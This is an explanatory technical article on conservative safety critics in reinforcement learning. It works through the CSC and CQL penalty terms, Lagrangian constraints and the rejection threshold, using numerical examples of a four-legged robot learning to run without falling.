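# Conservative safety critics: reinforcement learning that deliberately overestimates the risk of untried actions

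## What is a safety critic, and why make it overestimate risk?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts, receives a score, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely the agent's action is to lead to failure later. Designers train a conservative safety critic to overestimate this likelihood, so that it rates actions the agent has hardly tried as dangerous until data show otherwise.

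The idea dates from 2020 and addresses the damage that physical machines can cause when they learn by trial and error. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) gave the example of a four-legged robot that is learning to run as fast as possible, falls, and damages itself too badly to try again. They conceded that learning a complex skill without any failures is probably impossible, so the realistic aim is to keep falls few while the robot learns.

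### Reward, cost and a robot that must not fall

At each step the robot is in some state $s$, which covers its joint angles, speed and tilt, and takes an action $a$, a command to its motors. The environment returns a new state $s'$ and a reward $r$, here a number that grows with forward speed. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns states into actions, usually with some randomness, and in current systems it is a neural network. The robot is trained to maximise its return, the sum of rewards over time, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

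Value functions predict the return. $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the robot first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. The advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. A critic is a network that estimates one of these functions.

Critics learn through the Bellman update, which Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes as writing the value of the present as immediate reward plus the discounted value of the future:

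$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

Here $a'$ is the action the policy would take in the next state. The critic's training target includes its own estimate for the next step, a practice known as bootstrapping, so training does not require a finished run. The transitions come from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that training reuses, including experience from older versions of the policy.

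Nothing so far says that the robot must not fall. The obvious fix is to subtract a large number from the reward whenever it does. Bista warns against relying on this: an agent facing a collision penalty of 100 may still choose the collision if it expects more reward elsewhere, or if the penalty is on the wrong scale. The usual alternative is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the environment returns a second signal, the cost, and the agent solves

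$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_R$ and $J_C$ are expected total reward and cost and $d$ is the limit. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the simplest possible cost, 1 when the robot falls and 0 otherwise, and a fall ends the episode. The total for an episode is then either 0 or 1, so its expected value is just the probability of falling. They write the limit as $\chi$. A failure limit of 0.03 allows three falls per hundred episodes on average. It promises nothing about any particular episode, a weakness of expected-cost limits in general that the survey *Physical AI* (2026) also points out.

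### What the critic predicts and what it is for

Put cost in place of reward in the value function and the result is a safety critic, $Q_C(s,a)$. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, built one for the case of outright failure. With $I(s) = 1$ for a failed state and 0 for any other, their version of the Bellman equation is

$$Q_C(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q_C(s',a')\right]$$

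If the robot is already on the floor, the value is 1. Otherwise, it is the discounted estimate for the next step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a fall that is certain to happen in three steps gives a value of 0.73, and one that is certain in ten steps gives 0.35. Because each estimate depends on the next, a robot that has leaned too far gets a high value before it falls. A classifier with the labels "fallen" and "upright" would be of little use here because it would label that robot "upright".

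The critic's risk estimate depends on the policy being followed, since the same lean makes a walking robot fall if its gait is clumsy but is harmless if it can recover. Srinivasan and colleagues observed that if the training data include runs by an early, random policy, the critic can classify even a careful action as unsafe because reckless actions followed it. They therefore train the critic on recent runs in which it was already restricting the policy.

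A safety critic has two uses, and the first is to veto actions. The policy proposes an action, and if $Q_C(s,a)$ is above a threshold, the agent discards it and draws another. Srinivasan and colleagues show the effect of this threshold in a small navigation task, where the short route to the goal runs between two lava pits and random noise disturbs every move. With a threshold of 0.2 the agent takes the short route, and with 0.05 it takes the long way around.

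The second use is to steer the policy updates. Training adds the critic's estimate to the policy's objective, so the policy gradually learns to propose safer actions and fewer need to be vetoed.

Srinivasan and colleagues combine the two. They first let a simulated four-legged robot practise at 0.3 metres per second in a setting where falls did not matter, then trained it to run at 0.4 metres per second. While learning the faster gait, it fell in about 5% of cases, roughly a third as often as a robot trained without the safety critic. An ordinary critic, which does not deliberately overestimate risk, can therefore prevent many falls. However, their safety proof assumes that the practice data cover every state and action the robot meets later, and they leave unfamiliar actions to future work.

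### The Lagrangian method

Steering requires an exchange rate between speed and falls. The Lagrangian method, the standard way to solve a CMDP, learns that rate during training. It replaces the constrained problem with a single objective,

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

and alternates between two steps. The first improves the policy on $L$ with the multiplier $\lambda$ held fixed. The second adjusts the multiplier, with a step size $\eta$:

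$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

Suppose the limit is 0.03, the step size is 10, and the robot falls in 8% of episodes. Then $\lambda$ rises by 0.5, which increases the policy's penalty for falling. Once the rate is down to 1%, $\lambda$ drops by 0.2 per update. Bista calls the multiplier a learned price. In Bista's example, a drone that relays network traffic can move to a busy spot or hover. Moving has a reward advantage of 5.2 and a cost advantage of 1.4, while hovering has 2.8 and 0.2. (A positive cost advantage means the action is more costly than the policy's average.) On reward alone, the drone should move. At $\lambda = 4$, moving is worth $5.2 - 4 \times 1.4 = -0.4$ and hovering is worth 2.0, so the drone should hover.

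The multiplier $\lambda$ adapts only in response to violations, so the method cannot rule them out during learning. The policy also tends to swing back and forth across the limit. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, attribute this to the multiplier, because $\lambda$ falls once the policy is inside the limit, so reward dominates again and the policy drifts back out.

A less visible weakness is that the method depends on accurate cost estimates. The policy step uses the safety critic, and in many implementations the multiplier step does too. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a small error near the limit can then push $\lambda$ in the wrong direction. If the robot's true fall rate is 0.035 and the critic estimates 0.028, the penalty for falling decreases when it should increase.

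### Why the estimates come out too low

Because the agent acts on the critic's estimates, overestimates and underestimates of risk don't cancel out as they otherwise would.

Suppose the robot is on a slope and can shift its weight to the left or to the right. Both actions have a true cost of 0.10. The critic's estimate for each is off by 0.05, upwards or downwards with equal chance, and the two errors are independent. Each estimate taken alone is unbiased. Now let the agent pick the action with the lower estimate:

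| Estimate, left | Estimate, right | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The four rows are equally likely, so the lower estimate averages 0.075, while the action the robot takes still has a risk of 0.10. Choosing the minimum favors estimates that are too low. The gap grows with more options, and with ten such actions the expected minimum is barely above 0.05, because it is very unlikely that all ten estimates are too high.

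In general, for errors $\epsilon_a$ that average zero,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a \big(Q_C(s,a) + \epsilon_a\big)\Big] \le \min_a Q_C(s,a)$$

Wu and colleagues credit the argument to a 1993 paper by Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz. The better-known version is about reward rather than risk. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated reward ends up overestimating reward.

A robot's policy network shifts by small gradient steps towards actions with a better score, rather than comparing a list of actions and taking the one with the lowest estimated cost. Cost enters that score only while $\lambda$ is above zero. When it does, the steps also favour actions whose cost is underestimated. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to gradient-trained policies, under a condition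 on the critic's error. Both they and Wu and colleagues measured the underestimate in working algorithms.

The Bellman update then spreads the error to earlier states. Suppose the estimate for the slope is too low by 0.025, as in the table. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target for the step leading onto the slope is too low by 0.0225. If selection at that earlier state removes another 0.025, the estimate one step further back is too low by about 0.043. Small errors at individual states can therefore add up to a larger one. Gao and colleagues describe the result as accumulating bias that produces increasingly unsafe policies, since the policy moves towards actions that look both rewarding and safe.

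The problem is more basic for actions missing from the replay buffer, because the critic has no evidence about them. Training fits the critic only at actions in the buffer, but the Bellman target uses its estimate for whatever action the current policy would take next. If the buffer contains few or no examples of that action in that state (a poorly covered action), the network has to extrapolate, and the data do little or nothing to keep its estimate accurate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, described how a policy that maximises the critic's estimate of reward drifts towards unfamiliar actions whose estimates are too high. A policy that also tries to keep cost down will drift towards unfamiliar actions whose cost estimates are too low. Gao and colleagues add that a freshly initialised critic probably starts with estimates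 that are too low in regions where the true cost is high, which is where underestimates do the most harm.

Safety critics don't always underestimate risk. Srinivasan and colleagues found that stale data from a reckless policy can make a critic overestimate it, and *Safety Modulation* (2025) adds a regularising term to prevent overestimation of future risk. Liu and colleagues compare the critic's average estimate with the cost measured in recent runs and subtract the difference, whether the estimate was too high or too low. Selecting actions for their low estimated risk consistently biases the estimates downwards, but whether this outweighs other errors in a given system has to be measured.

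### The two errors have different prices

A reward critic can be badly wrong and still useful. If it adds 5 to every action's estimate, the ranking stays the same, and so does the best choice. Wu and colleagues make this point, as does *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) for agents that learn from recorded data. The same kind of error matters in a safety critic, because the agent compares each estimate with a fixed limit. If the critic underestimates every cost by 0.05, the ranking is still correct, but an action with a true cost of 0.12 passes a limit of 0.10.

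Overestimating risk also has different consequences from underestimating it. *C-MCTS* (2023) describes a planner that searches a tree of possible futures and uses a safety critic to cut off dangerous branches. It explains that when the critic overestimates risk, the planner removes an acceptable branch, so the plan stays safe but may be worse than it could have been. When the critic underestimates risk, the planner keeps a dangerous branch, and the agent follows it and acts unsafely. For the robot, an overestimate means walking more slowly than necessary, while an underestimate means a fall and perhaps a broken leg.

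Underestimates of risk tend to correct themselves: the agent tries the action, fails, and the failure enters the training data. *C-MCTS* relies on this loop, which is safe because it gathers the data in a simulator. On hardware, each correction requires a real fall. Overestimates are harder to correct because an action that the agent always vetoes produces no new data. A false alarm can therefore last indefinitely unless the critic learns from similar actions that the vetoed one is safe.

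This asymmetry is a reason to overestimate risk, but not everywhere. A critic that returned 1 for every action would be as cautious as possible but useless, because it could not distinguish standing still from a somersault. Gao and colleagues say overestimation helps in high-cost regions, where it discourages dangerous exploration; elsewhere it is mostly a hindrance. A designer wants a critic that raises its estimates where data are scarce and leaves them roughly unchanged where the robot has plenty of experience.

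By mid-2020, a very similar method already existed for reward. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), by Kumar and colleagues, is designed for agents that learn from a fixed dataset and cannot test their guesses. It adds a penalty to the critic's training that lowers the estimated reward of actions the dataset covers poorly. A cautious estimate errs low for reward but high for cost, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CQL, reversed the penalty's sign and applied it to cost. They named the resulting algorithm Conservative Safety Critics (CSC).

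## How does the training penalty raise risk estimates?

Training an ordinary critic minimises the squared difference between its estimates and the Bellman targets for the actions in the replay buffer. CQL adds a penalty term to that loss.

### The penalty in Conservative Q-Learning

Kumar and colleagues begin with a simple loss for a reward critic:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

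Here $\mathcal D$ is the dataset, $y(s,a)$ is the Bellman target, $\pi$ is the current policy, and $\alpha$ is a positive penalty weight that the designer chooses. The squared term keeps the estimates for recorded actions near their targets. The $\alpha$ term lowers the estimates for actions the policy would choose in the recorded states. If $\alpha$ is large enough, the estimate for every action in every recorded state is below the true value.

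That is more pessimism than the method needs. Policy training relies on the average estimate over the actions the policy takes, so only that average has to err low. Kumar and colleagues therefore subtract the average estimate for the recorded actions:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

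If an action is as common in the dataset as in the policy, the penalty has no net effect on its estimate. Subtracting the average weakens the guarantee, though. The policy's average estimate $\hat V(s)$ is still at or below the true value $V(s)$ in every recorded state, but the estimate for an individual action can be too high. Kumar and colleagues also prove that the guarantee holds for every policy only if the subtracted average uses the dataset's own action frequencies.

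The proof treats the critic as a table with a separate entry for each state and action, and assumes that every action occurs at least once in every recorded state. If the Bellman targets are exact, any positive $\alpha$ is enough. With limited data, the targets contain sampling error, which $\alpha$ has to outweigh. The required $\alpha$ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits to a state. It grows as the policy's choices come closer to those in the dataset, because the penalty then has less effect.

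Most of their experiments use a variant that takes its actions from somewhere other than the policy. It uses whichever distribution over actions makes the penalty largest, with a bonus for spreading the probability out. That distribution has an exact form, with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, and substituting it turns the penalty into

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big]$$

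The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum. For estimates of 1, 2 and 5, it equals 5.07, and about 94% of the downward push falls on the action rated 5. This suits a reward critic because a reward-seeking policy would choose that action. In robotics, Asayesh, Darani and colleagues (2026) still use this form in *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, but relax it for actions that agree with a policy trained on demonstrations.

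Kumar and colleagues tested the log-sum-exp version on three datasets from a simulated hopping robot. It underestimated the policy's return by 43, 11 and 7 points, while the simple loss, which lowers the estimate for every action, underestimated it by 151, 23 and 157 points. Giving up the guarantee for individual actions brought the estimates much closer to the true values, although the two versions also differ in which actions' estimates they lower.

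### Reversing the sign

Bharadhwaj and colleagues swap the signs inside the penalty and train the safety critic by minimising

$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a\sim\pi}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q_C(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

Because of the minus sign, training can reduce the loss by raising the estimated risk of actions the current policy would take. Minimizing the next expectation lowers the estimated risk of actions stored in the buffer. The squared term fits the critic to the Bellman target, which is computed from cost instead of reward.

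Each training step draws a batch of transitions from the buffer. For every stored state, the program samples a new action from the policy and raises its risk estimate, then lowers the estimate for the stored action. The program doesn't need to calculate how common each action is, because common actions appear more often in the batch. Kumar and colleagues implemented CQL by adding only about 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm.

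Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that the penalty can also be read as an advantage. If the buffer holds only actions from the previous policy, the current policy's average estimate minus the buffer's average is the current policy's cost advantage over the previous one. They write $\Delta$ for the average amount by which the critic overstates this advantage.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* describes its loss as a sign reversal of "CQL($\mathcal H$)", the label for the log-sum-exp form, but the loss is actually the linear form. The log-sum-exp form does not work with a negative $\alpha$ because it would most strongly raise the estimate for the action with the highest estimated risk, which a cautious policy already avoids. To raise the estimates for the actions that look safest, a designer would have to use $\log\sum_a e^{-Q_C(s,a)}$ instead. Even then, the push would be nearly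 uniform, because risks lie between 0 and 1 and the weights of any two actions would differ by a factor of at most 2.7. The linear form avoids both problems because it samples actions from the policy.

### Three actions with the same true risk

For a critic stored as a table, the loss has an exact minimum. Take one state, and let $\pi_\beta(a|s)$ be the share of the buffer's visits to that state in which the robot took action $a$. This state's part of the loss is

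$$\sum_a \Big[-\alpha\,\pi(a|s)\,Q_C(s,a) + \alpha\,\pi_\beta(a|s)\,Q_C(s,a) + \tfrac12\,\pi_\beta(a|s)\big(Q_C(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each estimate is zero:

$$-\alpha\,\pi(a|s) + \alpha\,\pi_\beta(a|s) + \pi_\beta(a|s)\big(Q_C(s,a)-y(s,a)\big) = 0$$

Dividing by $\pi_\beta(a|s)$ and rearranging gives

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = y(s,a) + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

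Kumar and colleagues derive the same formula for reward, with a minus sign before $\alpha$. The risk estimate for an action goes up if the policy takes that action more often than it appears in the buffer, and down if less often.

Suppose the four-legged robot can take a short step, take a long step, or leap. Each action has a true risk of 0.02, the Bellman targets are exact, and $\alpha$ is 0.05.

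| Action | Share of buffer | Policy probability | Ratio | Change | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short step | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.625 | −0.019 | 0.001 |
| Long step | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.58 | +0.029 | 0.049 |
| Leap | 0.01 | 0.20 | 20 | +0.95 | 0.97 |

The critic now predicts that the leap will almost certainly end in a fall, although it is no more dangerous than the other two. The penalty raises the estimate when the policy proposes the leap, which happens in 20% of samples, and lowers it when the leap comes from the buffer, which happens in only 1%. The squared term counteracts the net increase, but it also acts on the leap in only 1% of samples, so the error must be large before the two effects balance. With a penalty weight of 0.05, they balance when $0.01 \times \text{error} = 0.05 \times (0.20 - 0.01)$, which gives an error of 0.95.

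The critic underestimates the risk of the short step, putting it at about a sixteenth of its true value. If $\alpha$ were above 0.053, the estimate would be negative, which is impossible for a probability. Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap the critic's estimates at 1, but this doesn't prevent negative estimates. Their experiments use $\alpha = 0.5$, which in this example would give −0.17 for the short step and 9.5 for the leap before capping. They also report nearly the same performance with $\alpha$ at 0.05 and at 5, although a hundredfold change should have made a large difference if their networks had followed the table's formula.

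### Too high on average, but not for every action

Weighted by the policy's probabilities, the three estimates average 0.209, about ten times the true risk. Weighted by the buffer's frequencies they average exactly 0.02, because the penalty only redistributes risk among the buffer's actions. The policy's average is always pushed up or left alone, since a little algebra turns the average change into a sum of squares:

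$$\alpha\sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}-1\right) = \alpha\sum_a\frac{\big(\pi(a|s)-\pi_\beta(a|s)\big)^2}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} = \alpha\,D(s)$$

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies $D(s)$ as the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. In the example it is 3.79, which gives an average overestimate of 0.189, nearly all of it from the leap. Bharadhwaj and colleagues call the result an upper bound on $Q_C$, but the formula supports this only for the policy's average. The bound can fail for a single action, as it does for the short step.

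A designer who wants to overestimate the risk of every action can drop the part of the penalty that lowers estimates. The three estimates then become 0.051, 0.099 and 1.02, each higher than before by $\alpha$. Constraints Penalized Q-Learning (CPQ), a later method for recorded data, uses this one-sided penalty. The drawback is extra pessimism about actions the robot already knows well.

The average is also tied to the policy that supplied the actions for the penalty. Suppose the new estimates lead to a policy that never takes the leap, and instead takes the short step 95% of the time and the long step 5%. Its average estimate is now 0.004, well below the true risk of 0.02, until the next critic update corrects it. Kumar and colleagues prove a version of their guarantee that still holds if the policy changes only slightly. With these numbers, their condition allows about 19 percentage points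 of probability to move between actions, but dropping the leap this way moves 45. CSC does limit each policy update, and its setting works out to at most about 7 points per update, averaged over states. But the closer the policy is to the buffer, the less change the guarantee allows, because the overestimate is smaller.

When the policy and buffer agree exactly, $D(s)$ is zero and the penalty has no effect on the solution, so a CSC critic trained only on the current policy's own actions would be an ordinary critic. Small differences also have little effect. If the policy took the short step 79% of the time, the long step 20% and the leap 1%, the average overestimate after one update would be 0.00003. The caution comes from the policy having moved away from its data, so an agent whose policy has barely moved gets almost none, however dangerous its surroundings.

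The penalty also doesn't measure how much evidence there is. The leap makes up 1% of the buffer whether the robot has visited the state a hundred times or a million times. After a million visits, the buffer holds 10,000 leaps, enough to show that leaping is fairly safe, yet the formula still adds 0.95. A rare action looks dangerous only if the policy favours it. If the policy proposed the leap only once in a thousand samples, the ratio would be 0.1 and the estimate would fall to −0.025.

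Reducing $\alpha$ as data accumulate would help, and Kumar and colleagues' theory allows it, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues list only one value. There is some evidence that an action's share of the data affects performance in practice. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that CQL did worse on two simulated locomotion tasks as the proportion of random data rose relative to expert data. More random data makes the expert's actions rarer, which increases the penalty on them, though having fewer expert examples could also explain the drop.

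### Actions and states without data

If an action never occurs in the buffer, $\pi_\beta(a|s)$ is zero and the formula no longer applies. If the risk estimates were stored in a table, nothing would counteract the penalty, and the estimate for that action would rise until it hit the cap. For a robot, almost every command the policy proposes is missing from the buffer, because motor commands are continuous and a new one usually differs slightly from every stored one.

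The penalty's effect depends on how the neural network generalises. The network's parameters are shared across commands, so raising the risk estimate for one command also raises it for similar ones. If the policy's command is close to stored commands, the upward and downward pushes mostly cancel. If it is far from them, the estimate rises. The distance needed for this depends on the network's architecture and training, and it need not match the physics. The network may give similar estimates for two commands that differ by a small amount of torque, even though one of them tips the robot over.

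Kumar and colleagues extend their guarantee to critics that are linear in a fixed set of features, but it then holds on average over the recorded states instead of at each one. The penalty weight must also be large enough to outweigh the error from features that cannot represent the true values. For neural networks, they analyse single small gradient steps, treating the network as approximately linear in its parameters. They leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

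One experiment tested whether trained networks rank actions as intended. At each recorded state of the hopping robot, it took the highest reward estimate among several random actions and subtracted the estimate for the recorded action. With CQL the difference was generally negative, so even the highest-rated random action scored below the recorded one. With BEAR, a method that keeps the policy close to the data but doesn't penalise the critic, the difference was generally positive and grew during training. This supports the idea that the penalty separates familiar from unfamiliar actions in a real network, at least for reward.

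The penalty acts only at states in the buffer. Training needs no estimates elsewhere, because even the next state in a Bellman target comes from a stored transition. But a moving robot can still reach a state it has never visited. If it has trained on a dry floor and steps onto ice, the critic extrapolates the risk of every action there, and the penalty has not directly raised any of those estimates.

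The penalty gives some indirect protection against unfamiliar states. To reach one, the robot often has to take an unfamiliar action first, and the critic will have raised its risk estimate for that action if the policy favours it. But a shove or a patch of ice can put the robot in a new state during an ordinary step. The penalty applies to that state only after the visit, once the state has entered the buffer, and this helps only if the robot still works.

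### How Bellman updates accumulate the overestimate

All the numbers so far come from one update with exact targets. Later updates pass the overestimate back to earlier states, as they do with any error, and the penalty adds its own increase each time. Kumar and colleagues solve for the point at which the estimates stop changing. With the sign reversed and no sampling error, the result is

$$\hat V_C(s) = V_C(s) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(s_0) + \gamma D(s_1) + \gamma^2 D(s_2) + \dots\big]$$

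where $s_0 = s$ and the later states are those the robot passes through under the current policy. The critic's overestimate at one state therefore includes the discounted mismatch between policy and buffer along the whole path ahead. If the mismatch is the same everywhere and the run is long, the total is $\alpha D/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that is a hundred times the effect of one update.

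Even a slight mismatch between the policy and the buffer can then matter. Suppose the policy takes the short step 75% of the time, the long step 22% and the leap 3%, while the buffer's proportions are 80%, 19% and 1%. With $\alpha = 0.05$, one update raises the policy's average estimate by 0.0024. If every state has the same mismatch, a hundred updates raise it by 0.15, and the increase approaches 0.24 with further updates. With the probabilities in the original table, the increase would approach almost 19 without the cap, so the critic would give nearly every state the maximum risk. Bharadhwaj and colleagues warn that when the overestimate is this large, the agent may find no action that passes its safety check.

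Because overestimates accumulate, the final estimate for an action is its true risk, plus its own term $\alpha(\pi/\pi_\beta - 1)$, plus $\gamma$ times the average overestimate at the next state. With slight mismatch, the short step's own term is −0.003, but later states add about 0.24, so the critic overestimates its risk as well. When an action is about to end the episode, later states add little or nothing. The critic is therefore most likely to underestimate the risk of familiar actions just before a fall, when the robot has the fewest chances left to recover.

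## How does the agent use the estimates while it learns?

CSC alternates between collecting data and training. It uses the safety critic to reject actions while the robot is moving and to guide the policy updates between batches of episodes.

### One epoch in order

Bharadhwaj and colleagues' algorithm trains three networks: the policy, a value function $V(s)$ for reward, and the safety critic $Q_C(s,a)$. One epoch runs as follows.

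1. Set the filter's threshold $\epsilon$ from the failure rate of the previous epoch.
2. In each state, draw an action from the policy. Execute it if $Q_C(s,a) \le \epsilon$, and otherwise draw again.
3. Store the state, action, next state, reward and cost in the replay buffer.
4. After the last episode, record the failure rate and update the policy by one limited step.
5. Update the critic with the conservative loss.
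6. Update the multiplier $\lambda$.

The policy update comes before the critic update, so a new fall affects the policy through the critic only an epoch later. It affects the filter sooner, because the next episodes start with the new threshold and the retrained critic.

The first epoch has no previous failure rate, so the algorithm uses a rate equal to the limit $\chi$, which makes the threshold zero. The critic is first updated after this epoch's episodes, so during them the filter accepts or rejects actions based on the arbitrary outputs of an untrained network. Designers can seed the buffer with recorded data, but this helps the filter in the first epoch only if they also train the critic on that data beforehand.

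### A threshold that few estimates can meet

Let $\hat p$ be the share of the last epoch's episodes that ended in failure. The threshold is

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat p)$$

Bharadhwaj and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.99$, and with a failure limit of 0.03 the formula gives these values:

| Failure rate in the last epoch | Threshold ε |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0003 |
| 1% | 0.0002 |
| 3% | 0 |
| 10% | −0.0007 |
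| 100% | −0.0097 |

After an epoch with 10% failures, no action with a non-negative risk estimate can pass. A single fall can have this effect: in an epoch of 33 episodes or fewer, one fall already puts the failure rate above 3%. (The printed algorithm adds up the failures without dividing by the number of episodes, but its comments call the result an average, and the formula makes sense only with an average.)

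The formula comes from the constraint on the policy update,

$$\hat p + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A_C(s,a)\big] \le \chi$$

where $\hat A_C$ is the critic's estimate of the cost advantage. The left side predicts the new policy's failure rate. It starts from the old rate and adds the average extra risk of the new policy's actions, multiplied by 100 because a discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of about a hundred steps. Solving for the advantage gives $(1-\gamma)(\chi-\hat p)$ as its largest permitted average.

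The filter applies this limit to $Q_C$ instead of the advantage, and to every action instead of the average. Both changes make the limit stricter, provided the estimates are not negative. A limit of 0.0003 is reasonable for an advantage, but $Q_C$ also includes the risk that all actions share.

Suppose the robot falls in 3% of its episodes, each episode lasts up to 500 steps (the length in the CSC experiments), and a fall is about equally likely at every step. The risk per step is then 0.00006. An accurate critic sums this risk over roughly a hundred steps, so a typical estimate is 0.006. That is 20 times the highest possible threshold, 0.0003, although the robot is within its limit. Even with discounting, a fall that is certain to happen in 800 steps, well after the end of the episode, would still give an estimate just above that threshold.

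Overestimation makes the test even harder for unfamiliar actions to pass, but familiar ones can pass because the penalty sometimes pushes their estimates below zero. In the earlier example with three equally risky actions, a penalty weight of 0.5 gave the short step an estimate of −0.17, which passes every threshold in the table, while the long step and the leap fail them all. The filter would then be separating the actions by familiarity rather than by risk.

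### When no action passes

If every action fails the test, the loop in step 2 never ends, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues stop it after 100 draws. Their description of this cap doesn't specify which action the robot then executes. If it executed the last draw, the filter would have no effect in that state, so a sensible rule is to execute the action with the lowest estimate of the 100. Either way, the robot doesn't need a separate safe controller, which some other methods assume the designer can provide. But it sometimes executes actions whose estimates are above the threshold, which weakens the guarantee on failures.

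With thresholds this low, reaching the cap is probably not rare. Under the lowest-estimate rule, the filter then compares the actions' estimates with each other instead of with a limit, so only their order matters. If the critic overestimates the risk of all 100 actions by 0.2, the robot still takes the same action. The large error that Bellman updates can accumulate is therefore harmless here if it raises every action's estimate equally. The penalty can still affect the order, because it favours actions that are more common in the buffer than in the policy. However, a larger penalty weight can leave the order unchanged. If CSC's code uses this rule, this may partly explain why changing the weight from 0.05 to 5 made so little difference to performance.

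The ranking fails if many estimates reach the cap of 1, because tied estimates give no reason to prefer one action over another. Choosing the action with the lowest of 100 estimates also favours actions whose risk the critic underestimates, the same selection effect that motivated the conservative critic. The penalty should reduce this problem for unfamiliar actions the policy favours, but it does not do so for familiar ones.

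The filter can choose only among actions the policy proposes. If the policy gives a recovery step a probability of 5%, a set of 100 draws contains it 99.4% of the time. At 1%, the figure drops to 63%. If the policy has lost most of its randomness, it proposes 100 nearly identical motor commands, and the filter can change very little. The algorithm includes an optional bonus for randomness, which would help keep alternatives available.

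### How the policy update uses cost

The policy update maximises the expected reward advantage subject to the constraint above, and it also limits how far the policy may move. To handle the constraint, Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the Lagrangian method, which combines reward and cost into a single advantage:

$$\tilde A(s,a) = A_R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma}\,\hat A_C(s,a)$$

The update raises the probability of actions with a positive $\tilde A$ and lowers it for the rest. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the effective weight on risk is $100\lambda$, so even a small multiplier $\lambda$ matters.

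In the three-action example with a penalty weight of 0.05, the critic estimated the leap's risk at 0.97 and the policy's average risk at 0.209. The leap's estimated cost advantage is therefore 0.76, although the true value is zero. Suppose the leap has a reward advantage of 0.2 because it covers more ground. The policy would learn to leap more often if the cost estimates were accurate, but the overestimate makes the combined advantage negative for any $\lambda$ above about 0.0026, so the policy learns to leap less often.

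The second constraint limits the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}\Big] \le \delta$$

CSC needs this limit because its estimates come from states that the old policy visited. A very different policy would reach other states, where the predicted failure rate could be very inaccurate. The program approximates the divergence by a quadratic function of the change in the network's parameters and computes the largest step this approximation allows. It then checks the actual divergence and shrinks the step if the divergence is too large. After 20 unsuccessful attempts, it leaves the policy unchanged.

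With $\delta = 0.01$, the policy changes slowly. In the three-action example, moving five percentage points of probability from the leap to the short step gives a divergence of 0.0099, which uses nearly the whole limit if other states change by a similar amount. The policy would need several epochs to stop proposing the leap, but the filter can prevent most of the leaps in the meantime.

### The robot's behaviour differs from its policy

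Because the filter rejects some proposals, the robot's actions do not follow the policy's probabilities. In the example, the policy proposes three different actions, and a set of 100 draws almost certainly includes the short step, which has the lowest estimate. If none of the three actions passes the filter, a robot that follows the lowest-estimate rule therefore takes the short step almost every time.

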